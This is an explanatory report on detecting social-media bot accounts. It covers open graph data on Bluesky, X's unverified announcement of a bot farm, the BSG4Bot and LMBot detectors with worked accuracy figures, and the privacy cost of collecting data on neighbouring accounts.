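Bluesky, a network that resembles Twitter, runs on an open protocol in which every user's posts, likes and follows are public records. Anyone can copy these records without paying or applying for access, and can subscribe to a live stream of new ones. Bluesky's interface returns at most 100 links per request, so listing the links in the worked example would take about 2,500 requests. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, is less open because users can hide their lists of followers.

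Each follow on Bluesky also has a date, which TwiBot-22 does not include, so a researcher could see whether an account gained all its followers in one night. The user's software writes the date, so an operator can falsify it, but anyone recording the live stream would know when the follow actually appeared.

Researchers need labels as well as an open graph to train or test a detector. The four benchmarks that Ran and colleagues used at the end of 2025 all come from Twitter. A detector trained on them would probably do badly on Bluesky, since detectors usually lose accuracy even when moved from one Twitter dataset to another. Bluesky users can follow someone without their consent, so the Bluesky graph can't be used to test the idea that accepted friend requests are the hardest links to fake. Bot operators can also read the graph, and could copy the way real users connect.

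### X's 200,000 accounts

On platforms without open data, the public must often rely on the company's own account of what it has found. In August 2026 X announced that it had identified a "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts, which it suspected were Chinese. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming, for example, that data centres were raising household electricity bills. X said it had suspended accounts that broke its authenticity rules.

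According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X did not give details about the operators or their links to China, say how many people the posts had reached, or explain what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing. It also did not explain what tied the accounts together, which could have been shared internet addresses, links between the accounts or similar posts. Each of these would support the claim to a different degree.

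Outsiders could check the posts' complaints about electricity, and TechRadar notes that genuine data supports many of them. They could not check whether software ran the accounts or whether one operator controlled them, because suspended accounts disappear from public view. With a list of the 200 accounts and an archive of their posts, they could have searched for coordination. Twitter used to publish such archives. If the accounts had still been online, their profiles and latest 200 posts would have cost about $200 at X's prices.

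Some indirect evidence supports the claim. In June, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of probably Chinese accounts for using ChatGPT to write similar criticism of data centres. That makes a campaign on the subject more plausible, but it doesn't show that X's 200 accounts belonged to it.

A platform that has all the data may not use it well. Facebook's own detector uses data on friends of friends. But on 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) set out the preliminary view that Meta, which owns Facebook, did not put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in large numbers, often automatically. Meta can still contest this.

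### Detectors that need less data

Some researchers have tried to get the benefit of a graph with less of it. *BSG4Bot* (2024) describes a detector that trains on a small subgraph for each account. An MLP first learns to classify accounts by their own features. The detector then ranks possible neighbours by a score that combines closeness in the graph with similarity:

p = 0.5 · π + 0.5 · s

Here π is the personalised PageRank score, the long-run share of time that a random walk spends at the candidate if it keeps jumping back to the starting account. The similarity s compares the MLP's internal representations of the two accounts and lies between 0 and 1. The detector keeps the candidates with the highest scores, links each directly to the starting account, and runs a graph network on the resulting graph.

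Because the π values for all accounts add up to 1, most of them are tiny, and similarity mostly decides the ranking. An account two steps away with π = 0.02 and s = 0.95 scores 0.485, while a direct neighbour with π = 0.15 and s = 0.30 scores 0.225. In TwiBot-22, selecting neighbours this way raised the average share of bots among a bot's neighbours from 12.7% to 18.0%.

The researchers trained the detector on TwiBot-22 in 4 hours 52 minutes, compared with 12 hours 35 minutes for BotRGCN and 21 hours 7 minutes for the relational graph transformer. This table compares its accuracy with that of the MLP it starts from:

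| Benchmark | MLP without links | BSG4Bot |
|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 83.9% | 89.2% |
| TwiBot-22 | 79.0% | 79.9% |
| MGTAB | 84.9% | 92.3% |

The gain on MGTAB looks large partly because the MLP is weak there. Other edge-free models have reached 90% to 91% on that benchmark.

*BSG4Bot* reduces training time and memory use on the graphics processor, but not the cost of collecting data. The program has to hold the whole graph, with every account's features, in ordinary memory before it can choose which neighbours to keep. In a cheaper variant of the worked example, a researcher might buy only the profiles of all 500 neighbours, for $5, and then the posts of the 20 most promising, for $20 instead of the $500 it would cost to buy everyone's posts.

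LMBot, the system of Cai and colleagues, needs the graph only for training. It relies on knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another:

1. RoBERTa reads each account's profile fields, description and posts as one text, and learns to classify the labelled accounts.
2. A graph network trains on the follow links, using RoBERTa's vector for each account as its features.
3. RoBERTa trains again, this time to match both the true labels and the graph network's probabilities.
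4. The last two steps repeat until the models stop improving.

The probabilities give RoBERTa more information than the labels do, since they include the graph network's confidence. Cai and colleagues soften the probabilities by dividing the network's outputs by a constant T before the softmax. Outputs of 2 for "bot" and 0 for "human" give a bot probability of 0.88 with T = 1 and 0.73 with T = 2.

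After training, RoBERTa classifies accounts without the graph network. On TwiBot-20, with a tenth of the labelled accounts for training, it was 85.6% accurate, compared with 84.1% for RoBERTa fine-tuned without distillation, 84.4% for BotRGCN and 84.7% for the relational graph transformer. The test set had about 9,460 accounts, eight times the usual number, so the standard error is about 0.4 points and the gain from distillation is probably real.

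After training to imitate a graph network, RoBERTa still has no data on who follows a new account. It can learn the network's judgements only where they are predictable from the account's own text and profile, and it agreed with the network on 96% of accounts. LMBot will miss a bot whose text and profile look entirely human and that can be detected only from its followers. Most bots in TwiBot-20 are evidently not like that, but bots whose posts are now written by language models may be.

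### Neighbours who did not agree

Collecting neighbourhood data means collecting data on people who are not under suspicion. In the worked example, a two-layer network needs records on about 250,000 accounts to classify one. The owners of those accounts may have chosen to make their profiles public, but they did not agree to have their data used to classify someone else, and would probably never find out.

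Platforms have cited privacy when refusing researchers data. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X sold equivalent data to anyone willing to pay $5,000 a month, so it can't be too sensitive for vetted researchers. This is a good answer to X, but it doesn't address the privacy of the neighbours, who did not agree to the sale either.

Safeguards can reduce the privacy risks. Article 40 requires researchers to protect the data and to request only what is necessary and proportionate, and Marsh and Seiling stress that scraping public data carries the same responsibilities. A graph network doesn't need anyone's name, so researchers can delete the usernames and original text once they have converted each neighbour's profile into numbers. Some risk remains because an unusual pattern of links can identify a person. Researchers would also need the names and posts again to check a suspicious cluster by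 hand.

Whether collecting neighbourhood data is proportionate depends on how much it helps. On TwiBot-20, removing the links from BotRGCN lowered its accuracy by about three points. That difference is a weak justification for storing the connections of millions of people to screen accounts routinely, particularly when LMBot gets similar accuracy without collecting any neighbours of the accounts it screens. Collecting connections is easier to justify when investigating a suspected campaign, since the links between its accounts may be the only evidence.
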